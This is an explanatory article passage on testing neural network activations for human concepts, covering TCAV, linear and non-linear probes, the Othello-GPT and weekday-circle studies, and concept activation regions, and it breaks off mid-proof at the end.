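# Verifying non-linear concept representations in neural network activations

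## What does it mean to test a network for a concept?

A neural network that recognises animals takes in the pixel values of a photograph and outputs a score for each of its labels, such as "zebra". The layers in between produce numbers that have no names. A concept test checks whether these numbers contain information about a property that people do have a name for, such as stripes in a photograph or the grade of a tumour on a slide. Researchers run such tests on trained networks to learn whether a model has picked up the features an expert would look for, or something irrelevant. For example, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, point to skin-cancer detectors that rely on surgical skin markings and band-aids instead of the lesion.

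*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known concept test, which looks for each concept as a single direction in the network's activations. Some later methods drop this linear assumption and represent a concept as a region of any shape or as a curved function, though most of their parts come from the linear test.

### Activations, readout and concept sets

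A layer's activations, written h, are the numbers it produces for an input x. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, has 100,352 activations after its last convolutional layer (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025, *FastCAV*). Each photograph is therefore one point in a space of 100,352 dimensions, called the layer's activation space.

Choosing a layer splits the network into two parts. The first part, g, maps the input pixels x to the activations at that layer, h = g(x). The second part, l, is the readout, which turns those activations into a prediction. The whole network is therefore f(x) = l(g(x)), and the readout's score for class k, here "zebra", is l_k(h).

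Nobody can write down a formula for "striped", so the user defines the concept by example. The positive examples are photographs of striped things, and the negative examples are photographs without stripes or, more often, photographs chosen at random. These concept sets need not come from the network's training data, and "striped" need not be one of its labels. The sets can be small. Kim and colleagues got a usable result for one class from 30 pictures per concept, taken from an image search engine, while Schmalwasser and colleagues advise at least 60.

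A probe is a separate model that learns to predict from the activations whether the concept is present. The network itself stays frozen throughout.

### The linear test, step by step

Suppose the question is whether stripes matter to the label "zebra". The user runs both concept sets through the network as far as the chosen layer and records the activations, which gives two clouds of points. A linear classifier then looks for a flat boundary (a hyperplane) with the striped photographs on one side and the others on the other:

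$$w \cdot h + b = 0$$

Here w is a list of weights, one per activation, and b is a constant. According to Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, the original software offers logistic regression but by default fits a linear support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary leaves the widest gap between the two clouds. Both methods assume that one flat boundary can separate the clouds, which is not true for some concepts.

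The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side. Scaled to length one, it is v = w/‖w‖. Moving a point along v increases the classifier's score for "striped".

Next comes the question of what such a move would do to the prediction. For each zebra photograph x, the user computes the directional derivative of the zebra score along v, that is, the rate at which the score changes as the activations take a vanishingly small step in the striped direction:

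$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{l_k(h + \varepsilon v) - l_k(h)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla l_k(h) \cdot v$$

The gradient ∇l_k(h) gives the sensitivity of the zebra score to each activation, and deep-learning software computes it in one backward pass. Its dot product with v is a single number for each photograph. A positive number means a little more "stripedness" would raise the zebra score.

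The last step is a count. If X_k is the set of zebra photographs, the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of them with a positive derivative:

$$\text{TCAV}_k = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

In an invented example, a layer has only two activations, v = (0.6, 0.8), and four zebra photographs have the gradients (2, −1), (−1, 0.5), (1, 1) and (0.5, 0). The derivatives along v are 0.4, −0.2, 1.4 and 0.3. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The photograph with 1.4 counts as much as the one with 0.3, because only the sign matters. A score near 1 means that, for almost every member of the class, the concept raises the network's output for that class, and a score near 0 means that it hardly ever does. A score around 0.5 shows no consistent effect.

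The count also needs non-linear operations between the layer and the output. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, left out layers followed only by linear operations. At those layers, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so a single CAV can score only 0 or 1.

### The significance test

A user can split random photographs into two sets, call one of them "the concept", and still get a CAV. If the activation space has far more dimensions than there are photographs, the classifier will usually separate the two sets perfectly. The resulting direction is meaningless, but the user can still compute a TCAV score for it.

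To guard against this, Kim and colleagues kept the same positives but drew new random negatives and trained a new CAV each time, typically for 500 runs. They then used a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differed from 0.5, the value they assumed for a concept with no effect. They halved the usual significance threshold because they were testing two hypotheses (a Bonferroni correction). In GoogLeNet, an image classifier, "dotted" had scored high for zebras in one layer. That result failed the test, and among the CAVs that passed, "striped" always ranked as the most important.

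Nicolson and colleagues measure the baseline instead of assuming it. They train 30 CAVs for the concept, each with different random negatives, and a second group of CAVs whose positives and negatives are both random pictures. They then compare the two groups' mean TCAV scores with a Welch's t-test, which does not require equal variances, and the concept passes if p is below 0.01. The mean score of the random CAVs is often very close to 0.5. When it isn't, this version is safer because it compares the concept's scores with those of meaningless directions in the same layer.

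Passing the test rules out little more than an accident of sampling, and a concept that the network ignores can still get a significant score. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the variance of the CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, but the TCAV score may still vary even when N is large. They warn that a user may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. This happens because some photographs have a derivative close to zero, where a small change in v can flip the sign and so change a whole vote. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no vote with a smooth curve, so that a derivative near zero counts as about half a vote.

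### The caption experiment

Testing whether TCAV scores track what a network relies on requires a network for which the answer is known. To build such networks, Kim and colleagues took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each, such as "cab" on a picture of a cab. They trained four networks, each with a different level of noise in the captions. At a noise level of 0.3, each picture had a 30% chance of carrying a random word instead of the right one. A network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption, or both.

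Kim and colleagues removed the captions and tested the networks again. A network that still classified cabs well must have been using the picture. The networks did so for cabs at every noise level. For cucumbers, they relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable. Kim and colleagues also made one CAV from the images of each class and another from captions with the surrounding pixels shuffled, and the TCAV scores followed the same pattern in both classes.

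They then tested the rival method of the day, saliency maps, with 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. These maps highlight the pixels to which a prediction is most sensitive. Each person saw maps made by two techniques from one network (noise either 0% or 100%) and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. People got the right answer from the maps 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

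This is encouraging but rather thin evidence for TCAV. It covers only three classes and four small-scale cases, the ground truth is approximate, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and they showed the match in plots without quantifying it. Saliency maps did badly in the human study, but participants were not given TCAV scores to interpret, so the study does not directly compare the two methods.

Later methods compute the vector more simply. Schmalwasser and colleagues skip the classifier and point the CAV from the mean of all the activations to the mean of the positives, which is up to 63.6 times faster at similar accuracy. *ConEx* (2026) also takes a difference of means and uses it to make saliency maps for concepts. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes how a concept vector in a language model can be used to monitor how active a concept is, or added to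 the activations to steer the model towards that concept.

### Decodable, used, discovered

"The network has the concept of stripes" can mean several things, and much confusion about concept tests comes from mixing them up. It may mean that stripes are decodable, so a probe can tell from the activations whether a photograph has them. It may mean that the network uses stripes, so its prediction depends on them. Or someone may take it as a discovery that stripes belong on the correct list of concepts by which the network works.

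The linear test checks whether a concept can be decoded from the network's activations. The evidence is the classifier's accuracy on photographs it was not trained on, which Nicolson and colleagues say is typically 80 to 95%. The accuracy also roughly indicates where in the network a concept becomes available. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to decode at every depth, whereas accuracy for objects and people rose in the later layers.

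The linear test estimates whether the network uses a concept. Schnoor and colleagues use classifier accuracy to assess whether a concept is encoded and the derivative to assess whether it matters to the prediction. But the derivative describes only an infinitely small step, and the test doesn't involve changing the activations and observing the result. Also, v may point towards more than stripes if striped things in the concept set tend to share some other feature.

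Even in a simple example, a concept can be decoded accurately from every layer tested while the TCAV estimate of its influence depends on the layer. Nicolson and colleagues could decode "striped" from a ResNet-50 with more than 96% accuracy in every layer they tested. For the classes tiger and leopard, TCAV scores from a late layer indicated that stripes had a positive influence, but scores from earlier layers indicated no sensitivity to stripes.

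Huang and Chang (2025) demonstrate this more sharply in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. This kind of network cuts the image into patches and keeps a separate set of activations, called a token, for each patch, plus one summary token. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens, and transplanted tokens from one image's run into another's to see whether the answer changed. In the final layers, the probes read the count from the shapes' tokens with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting those tokens didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, yet moving one shape's token from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2.

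Activations can therefore contain information that doesn't affect the output, and they can affect the output even when a probe decodes little from them. These results come from one network on a synthetic task, and the transplants used 20 pairs of images. The probes were also linear, so they may have missed a count that the middle layers encoded non-linearly.

Correlations in the test data can also mislead. Rane and colleagues took a skin-cancer classifier that had never seen the rim of a microscope lens and tested it on images in which they had pasted this artefact onto melanomas. The more closely the artefact and melanoma were correlated in the test images, the more weight a linear probe gave to the artefact, up to 12% of the total for 18 candidate concepts and classes, even though the network could not have learned to rely on it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used interventions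 and similarly found that many of the features a probe weighted heavily were readouts of the model's behaviour, not causes of it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the point as settled and classes decodability as a correlational claim.

Whoever draws up the list of concepts is responsible for choosing the right ones. A user who tests stripes, dots and zigzags will get a score for each, but won't learn from those scores that the network also uses the shape of the mane. Rane and colleagues give a medical example in which sex, age and income may all score highly for a model that detects brain disease, but the model may still rely on a genuine biological marker that nobody put on the list.

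The user is also responsible for choosing the negatives. When Nicolson and colleagues tested a melanoma classifier for the signs dermatologists look for, random negatives gave poor CAVs, with accuracies of 50–65%. Using negatives that experts had labelled as lacking the sign raised the accuracies to 60–75%. But the CAV for "regular vascular structures" was then more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other, probably because the two shared their negatives. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that these CAVs did not represent the concepts they were labelled with, and declined to interpret the scores.

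The method of Rane and colleagues can partly check whether the list of concepts is complete. It divides the variation in a layer's activations among the listed concepts and the outcome, and measures the share that none of them accounts for. A large unexplained share could mean either that the network relies on a concept missing from the list, or that a listed concept is present in a form too non-linear for a linear method to capture.

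## When is a straight boundary not enough?

A network can separate all its classes with flat boundaries and still represent a concept that no flat boundary can pick out. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier that tells tigers, lions, cows and zebras apart. The concept is stripes, which only the tigers and zebras have.

### Four animals on a plane

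The problem is easy to check by hand with invented coordinates. Suppose a layer has only two activations, h₁ and h₂, and all photographs of a species land close to one point:

| Animal | h₁ | h₂ | Striped? | h₁ × h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| Zebra | −1 | −1 | yes | 1 |
| Lion | 1 | −1 | no | −1 |
| Cow | −1 | 1 | no | −1 |

Straight lines are enough to tell the species apart. Tigers are the only animals for which h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, and lions are the only ones for which h₁ − h₂ is greater than 1. Reversing the signs gives the lines for zebras and cows.

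A linear probe for stripes needs weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b that make its score positive for the striped animals and negative for the plain ones:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{tiger:}\quad & w_1 + w_2 + b > 0 \\
\text{zebra:}\quad & -w_1 - w_2 + b > 0 \\
\text{lion:}\quad & w_1 - w_2 + b < 0 \\
\text{cow:}\quad & -w_1 + w_2 + b < 0
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the first two lines gives 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives 2b < 0. No value of b satisfies both, so the best straight boundary gets three species right and one wrong. A CAV made from a difference of means does even worse. With equal numbers of each species, the striped photographs and the full set both average (0, 0), so the vector has length zero. The product h₁ × h₂, however, separates striped from plain on its own.

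Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that there is no reason to expect a network to separate concepts linearly. The last layer of many classifiers can only draw flat boundaries between classes, so training pushes the classes apart in a way that suits such boundaries. The training labels don't specify which animals have stripes, so training doesn't directly push the network to separate striped animals from others in the same way.

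This example shows that a linear probe can fail, but not that it often will. It depends on the four clusters lying in one plane. A flat boundary can split four points into any two groups if they don't all lie in one plane, and real layers have thousands of dimensions in which the clusters can spread out.

### Three ways to be non-linear

A concept can be spread over several separate clusters. For stripes, a network might represent zebras, tigers and pinstriped shirts in different parts of activation space, with plain things in between. A kernel classifier can separate the striped things from the plain ones because it classifies a point by its closeness to known examples.

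Activations can also lie along a curve. Suppose the seven days of the week sit in order around a circle. A straight line can cut off Saturday and Sunday because they are neighbours, but it can't separate Monday and Thursday from the other five days. A linear function also can't number the days from one to seven, because it rises along one half of the circle and falls along the other.

Finally, a concept can combine simpler ones. The standard example is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two features is present. In the table above, the plain animals are those with exactly one positive activation. A linear probe can detect the sign of either activation, but not whether the two signs match. A polynomial probe can detect whether they match because it also takes products of activations as inputs.

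These categories overlap. The four animals form separate clusters, and "striped" is also a combination of two simpler features.

### How far do directions go?

The *linear representation hypothesis* is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) accept a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have such a direction, but dispute a strong version, that all of them do.

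Researchers have found directions for many concepts, sometimes in networks not trained to recognise them. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026) studied DINOv3, a vision network, after further training on photographs of wild gorillas. This training rewarded the network for placing pictures of the same gorilla close together and pictures of different gorillas further apart, and used no labels for sex or age.

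Linear probes could nevertheless read both sex and age from the activations. On gorillas used in neither the probe training nor the gorilla training, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.91 for sex and 0.89 for age. For sex, this is the chance that the probe correctly ranks a random picture of a male against a random picture of a female, and guessing would give 0.5. A probe trained on one photograph each of 46 gorillas still separated the sexes well in the middle and late layers.

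Nolting and colleagues then added the sex direction to a picture's activations and looked up which other gorillas were now most similar in the network's representation. In 24% of cases, the match changed from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex, compared with under 4% for random directions. Fewer than 1% of these changes pushed the result outside the normal range of the network's outputs. The age direction was less convincing, because it had a substantial effect only at strengths that also damaged the representation.

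This is good evidence that the network uses a linear direction for sex. Gorilla training didn't create that direction, since DINOv3 separated the sexes about equally well beforehand. The study compared only linear probes, so it can't show whether a curved boundary would have done better than 0.91. Sex may also suit a single direction unusually well in these animals, since the probe put adult females at one end, mature males at the other, and maturing males, which are hard to tell from females by eye, in between.

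### Days on a circle

The days of the week are the best-known candidate for a curved representation. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B using sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations as sums of a few learned directions. They grouped similar directions, and some groups defined a plane in which the days, or the months, lay in calendar order around a circle.

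A circle lies in a flat plane, so two linear probes can recover a day's position on it by reading one coordinate each. Engels and colleagues therefore call their features linear in that they occupy a flat subspace, and non-linear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension. A single CAV would still miss one of the two coordinates.

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, even though it had both circles.

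The researchers then intervened on the two more capable models. They trained a linear probe to map the activations of the word "Monday" to a point on a circle, moved that point to the position of another day, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying in the whole layer from a prompt about the other day. So the models do seem to take the starting day from this plane.

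It is less clear that the circle is a continuous curve. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay a little towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" a little towards Tuesday, as if the arcs between the days stood for the time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and found little support for it:

- Clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, when neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.
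- When a prompt asked for an hour, moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally long step off the circle, along the direction that separates "late" from "early", changed it by one to two hours.
- Prompts expressing doubt between two days moved the activations towards the centre of the circle, not along the arc from one day to the other.
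- When the researchers moved the activations around the circle at an early layer, the model's output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly in between.

Ordinary web text didn't fill the arcs either. Context shifted the activations a lot, but it shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, the activations formed seven distinct clusters.

On this evidence, "day of the week" looks more like seven clusters that happen to lie in a ring than like a curved concept. Anyone can fit a smooth curve through seven points, so the fit is no evidence about the space between them. The result may not hold for other concepts, because days have only seven distinct values and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work. They also acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how reliable low sensitivity is as a sign that an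 activation is one the model normally produces.

Gupta and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Feucht and colleagues, which found that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using that circle for the computation. This is compatible with the interventions on the weekday circle, which show that the models read the starting day from the plane. The models may still do the sum in some other way.

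### The Othello board

Some concepts look non-linear only because of how people define them. A clear example comes from Othello, a game in which players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip any enemy discs they trap in a row. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million random games. The training data contained only the names of squares, not the board or the rules, but the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

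To test whether the model represented the board, Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to predict from the model's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, only a little better than the 27 to 29% error on an untrained network. The researchers then used a small two-layer neural network as the probe. Its error fell to 1.7% at the best layer but stayed above 25% on the untrained network.

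Li and colleagues also checked that the model used this information. They adjusted the activations for a game position step by step until the non-linear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions should then match the legal moves on the altered board. They counted as errors the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it predicted. The intervention reduced the average from 2.68 errors per position to 0.12. On boards that can't arise in legal play, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. They concluded that the representation of the board appeared to be non-linear "in an essential way".

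*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same trained model but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was, instead of black or white. With the new labels, a linear probe got 99.6% of squares right at the best layer, compared with about 75% for a linear probe and 98.7% for a non-linear probe using the black and white labels.

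Nanda and colleagues also simplified the intervention. To turn an enemy disc into a friendly one, they added the "mine" direction to the activations at each layer, without a step-by-step search. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier non-linear method and 2.72 for no intervention. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the earlier method.

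*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) confirmed the finding on separately trained models. The linear probe worked even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT.

The relabelling works because "black" combines two simpler features, whether the disc is "mine" or "yours" and whether the move is odd or even. Black plays on odd-numbered moves, so a disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd move or "yours" on an even one. If m is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and t is 1 for an odd move and −1 for an even one, the disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. This is the same pattern as the four-animal table, with the black discs in the places of the tiger and the zebra. No flat boundary can separate black discs from white ones using these two features, though one can easily separate "mine" from "yours". A user who tested only positions from odd moves would never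 notice the problem, because "black" and "mine" would be the same label.

So the non-linearity came from how the concept was defined. Black and white are natural labels for someone watching the game, but a model that plays both sides can apply the same rule on every turn if it represents discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent. Nanda and colleagues make the same point with a thought experiment about gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance. If one neuron in a physics model contained the squared distance, it could be described as a non-linear representation of distance or as a linear representation of the quantity the formula needs. They think the right description may depend on the observer.

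The non-linear probe was still useful. It correctly showed that the model represented the state of the board, and interventions made with it worked almost as well as the later ones. Someone who had used only linear probes with the obvious labels would have concluded that Othello-GPT represented little about the colours of the discs. Users can't count on finding better labels, even ones that seem obvious in hindsight, and some users have no choice of label. For example, a pathologist who wants to know whether a network represents tumour grade has to use the grades that doctors define.

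### A code that new labels didn't straighten

Relabelling doesn't always help. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. Recurrent networks read one symbol at a time and keep a single list of activations as their memory. The trained networks had between 48 and 1,024 activations, and even the smallest repeated 95% of the sequences perfectly.

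Csordás and colleagues wanted to know how the memory stored the symbol at each position. They first looked for a separate flat subspace for every position, swapped its contents for those from another sequence, and checked whether the network now repeated the sequence with the new symbols in the right places. They then changed the concept from single symbols to pairs of neighbouring symbols and tried again. Their third method assumed a non-linear "onion" code, in which a symbol's direction shows what it is and its size shows where it belongs. The table gives the share of interventions that worked:

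| Activations in the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single symbols | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear, pairs of symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

As in the Othello case, the representation in the network with 256 activations looks non-linear until one defines the concepts as pairs. For the two smallest networks, neither the original definition nor the pair definition works, but the onion method does.

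A decimal number gives a rough idea of the onion code. Suppose a memory stores the digits 3, 7 and 2 as 3 + 0.7 + 0.02 = 3.72. To read the 7, one has to identify the 3 and subtract it, so that the 7 becomes the largest part of what is left. Rescaling 3.72 is not enough. The small networks similarly output the first symbol, receive it back as their next input and remove it from memory, which uncovers the second.

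An ordinary non-linear probe can also fail here. Csordás and colleagues trained a neural-network probe to read the whole sequence at once from a network with 64 activations, and it failed, as did a linear probe. Only probes that removed one symbol at a time succeeded. So even a flexible probe can miss information that the network uses if it isn't built to decode that information in the right order.

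The onion method also works on the largest networks, where linear subspaces are clearly present, so a successful intervention doesn't prove that a network uses only the onion code. The case against the strong linear hypothesis rests on the smallest networks, where the linear methods fail. These are tiny models on an artificial task, and the onion code suits only memories that a network reads back in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could appear in large language models, which have to fit a huge number of features into relatively few activations, but they didn't test this.

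## How do concept activation regions test for a concept spread over several clusters?

A concept activation region, or CAR, is the part of a layer's activation space where a classifier predicts that the concept is present. It can have any shape and may consist of several separate pieces. Crabbé and van der Schaar designed CARs for cases like the four animals, where tigers and zebras share their stripes but lie far apart. The user still supplies positive and negative examples and the network stays frozen, but the probe is different, so the scores are too.

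### The smoothness assumption

The linear test assumes that a flat boundary separates the positives from the negatives. CAR relies on a weaker assumption, concept smoothness, which Crabbé and van der Schaar adapted from semi-supervised learning (training with labels for only some of the examples). A layer encodes a concept if one can divide its activation space into two parts so that:

- the CAR contains many more positives than negatives;
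- the rest of the space contains many more negatives than positives;
- two points that lie close together, in an area with plenty of activations, fall on the same side of the division.

Every linearly separable concept meets these conditions, because the flat boundary can serve as the division. The four animals meet them too, because the CAR could consist of two circles, one around the tigers and one around the zebras.

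The test fails for a concept that switches between present and absent over tiny distances. For example, in the decimal version of the onion code, a memory stores three digits as a number such as 3.72. That number ends in 2, but its neighbours 3.71 and 3.73 do not. The concept "the last digit is 2" therefore consists of a hundred isolated points with negatives on either side, and a user would need examples near all of them.

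Crabbé and van der Schaar don't put a number on "many more". In practice, the evidence for smoothness is the classifier's accuracy on examples it wasn't trained on.

### Kernels and concept density

To find the region, the method needs a measure of closeness. A kernel is a function κ(h, h′) that takes two points and returns a number that grows as they get closer. Crabbé and van der Schaar mostly use the Gaussian kernel:

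$$\kappa(h, h') = \exp\left(-\gamma^2 \|h - h'\|^2\right)$$

Here ‖h − h′‖ is the straight-line distance between the points, and γ is a width parameter. With γ = 1, closeness is 1 for identical points and falls to 0.37 at a distance of 1, 0.018 at a distance of 2 and 0.0001 at a distance of 3. A larger γ makes closeness fall faster, so each example affects only the points near it.

The concept density of a point is its average closeness to the positives minus its average closeness to the negatives. With N examples of each kind, whose activations are h⁺ₙ and h⁻ₙ, it is:

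$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_n^+) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_n^-)$$

This number can be negative, unlike a probability density. A value near zero is ambiguous because the point may be far from every example or equally close to both kinds.

The four animals show how this works. Suppose the concept sets contain one photograph of each species, at the invented coordinates used earlier, and γ = 1. The tiger point (1, 1) has a closeness of 1 to itself. The zebra at (−1, −1) is √8 away, which gives e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0003. The lion and the cow are each 2 away, which gives e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018. The density at the tiger point is therefore:

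$$\rho(1, 1) = \frac{1 + 0.0003}{2} - \frac{0.018 + 0.018}{2} \approx 0.48$$

The zebra point also has a density of 0.48, and the lion and cow points have −0.48. The origin is equally far from all four animals, so its density is 0.

For these four points, the formula also factorises:

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{2}\left[e^{-(h_1-1)^2} - e^{-(h_1+1)^2}\right]\left[e^{-(h_2-1)^2} - e^{-(h_2+1)^2}\right]$$

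The first bracket is positive when h₁ is positive, and the second is positive when h₂ is, so the density is positive exactly where the two activations have the same sign. The product h₁ × h₂ follows the same rule, but here the rule comes from closeness to four examples, so the user didn't have to think of multiplying the activations.

The choice of kernel matters. With the linear kernel, κ(h, h′) = h · h′, the density becomes h · (μ⁺ − μ⁻), where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the averages of the positives and the negatives. This scores activations along the difference of means, which is zero for the four animals, so the method fails just as the linear method did.

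### From density to region

The simplest CAR would be the set of all points with positive density. Statisticians call this a Parzen window classifier. Its drawback is that it has to compare every new point with every concept example, so Crabbé and van der Schaar use a support vector classifier instead. It gives each example its own weight, a⁺ₙ or a⁻ₙ, and adds a constant b. A point lies in the CAR if:

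$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n^+ \, \kappa(h, h_n^+) - \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n^- \, \kappa(h, h_n^-) + b > 0$$

Training sets the weights and the constant b. Many weights may be zero, and the examples they belong to can be discarded after training. The examples with nonzero weights are the support vectors. If all the weights were equal and b were zero, the formula would reduce to the sign of the density. This happens with the four animals because of their symmetry. On real data, the CAR's boundary can differ from the one where the density changes sign, so a photograph may lie inside the CAR even though its density is slightly negative.

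The classifier and a density estimate also behave differently far from the examples. With a Gaussian kernel, every closeness term is almost zero there, so b alone determines whether the point counts as inside. The classifier therefore gives a definite answer even for an input that resembles nothing in the concept sets, whereas a density near zero gives some indication that the input is unfamiliar.

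The whole procedure is short:

1. Choose a layer and record its activations for equal numbers of positives and negatives.
2. Fit a support vector classifier to tell the two sets apart.
3. Measure its accuracy on examples that it wasn't trained on.
4. If the accuracy is high enough, treat the area it classifies as positive as the CAR.

Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend trying several kernels and comparing them on held-out examples. On handwritten digits, a Matérn kernel (another function of distance) classified the training examples perfectly, but the Gaussian kernel did better on new ones. Accuracy on the digits stopped improving at about 200 positive examples. For a network that recognises birds, they also searched automatically for the best kernel, width and error penalty for each concept, but the average accuracy in the last hidden layer was 93% with or without this tuning.

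### TCAR scores and overlaps

The TCAR score is the share of a class's examples whose activations lie in the CAR. If R is the CAR and X_k is the set of examples of class k, the score is:

$$\text{TCAR}_k = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : g(x) \in R\}|}{|X_k|}$$

If three out of four zebra photographs fall in the region for stripes, the TCAR score is 0.75. A TCAV score of 0.75 would instead mean that a small step along the CAV raises the zebra score for three out of four photographs. The TCAR formula doesn't include the readout l, so the score describes where the activations are and not what the network does with them.

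The same idea gives an overlap score for two concepts, which is the number of examples in both regions divided by the number in at least one:

$$\text{TCAR}_{1,2} = \frac{|\{x : g(x) \in R_1 \text{ and } g(x) \in R_2\}|}{|\{x : g(x) \in R_1 \text{ or } g(x) \in R_2\}|}$$

Suppose 40 digit images lie in the region for loops, 60 in the region for curves and 35 in both. Then 65 images lie in at least one region, and the overlap is 35/65, about 0.54. Crabbé and van der Schaar computed these overlap scores for their digit network and found that concepts that tend to appear together, such as loops and curves, had overlapping regions.

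CAR's equivalent of the CAV changes from point to point, because a curved boundary has no single perpendicular direction. At a point h, it is the gradient of the density, ∇ρ(h), which points in the direction in which the concept increases fastest. In the four-animal example, this direction is (1, 1) at (0.5, 0.5), towards the tigers, and (−1, −1) at (−0.5, −0.5), towards the zebras. Crabbé and van der Schaar note that the dot product of ∇ρ(h) with the gradient of the class score would extend the TCAV derivative to curved regions, but they use the TCAR count in their own comparison with TCAV.

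### Saliency maps for a concept

A user can also find out which pixels led the network to place a photograph in the striped region. The density ρ(g(x)) is a function that takes in pixels and returns one number, so any method that explains a network's output in terms of its inputs can also explain this number.

Crabbé and van der Schaar used Integrated Gradients, which starts from an uninformative baseline image, moves gradually towards the real one and adds up each pixel's effect on the density along the way. They used a black image as the baseline for digits and a heavily blurred copy of the photograph for birds. The pixel scores add up to the difference in density between the real image and the baseline. Pixels with positive scores therefore helped move the image towards the concept, and those with negative scores moved it away.

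The classifier can't replace the density here because it outputs only 0 or 1. A tiny change to a pixel almost never flips the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and it doesn't exist at the boundary. Crabbé and van der Schaar first tried a compromise, a density that used only the support vectors, but it often gave every pixel a score close to zero. They think this happens because Gaussian closeness falls so quickly with distance that an image that isn't near any of the few support vectors gets almost no density or gradient.

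Using all the concept examples makes it more likely that at least one is near the activation being tested. But every evaluation then involves every example, so Crabbé and van der Schaar used at most 250 positives and stored the activations of the concept sets. They tuned the kernel width in 1,000 trials so that the sign of the density separated the positives from the negatives. In the demonstration that Crabbé published with the code, this tuning comes after fitting the classifier and before computing the maps.

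The resulting maps differed from ordinary saliency maps for the class prediction, with correlations below 0.25 in absolute value on all three datasets. Maps for different concepts also differed from each other, except for a few pairs that one would expect to be related. The correlation between loops and curves in digits was 0.71. For striped and solid-coloured backs in birds, which are mutually exclusive, it was −0.86.

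This is evidence that the maps are specific to a concept, but it doesn't show that they highlight the right pixels. Some of the maps for breast colour marked pixels outside the bird's breast. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest that training the concept classifier on images with the relevant body part outlined might help, but leave this for future work.

### Rotating the activation space

The axes of an activation space are partly arbitrary. If you rotated all the activations at a layer and had the readout undo the rotation, the network would make exactly the same predictions, so it would be odd for a concept test to give a different answer.

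Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that CAR gives the same answer after any such change that preserves distances, as long as the kernel is radial, meaning that it depends only on the distance between two points. The Gaussian kernel is radial. Write the change as τ, so that ‖τ(h) − τ(h′)‖ = ‖h − h′‖ for every pair of points. The new network computes τ(g(x)) at the chosen layer, and its readout first applies the inverse of τ. The proof then has three steps:

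1. Distances stay the same, so the kernel returns the same value for every pair of points.
2. The density is an average of kernel values, so it also stays the same for every input. The saliency maps depend on the density alone, so they don't change.
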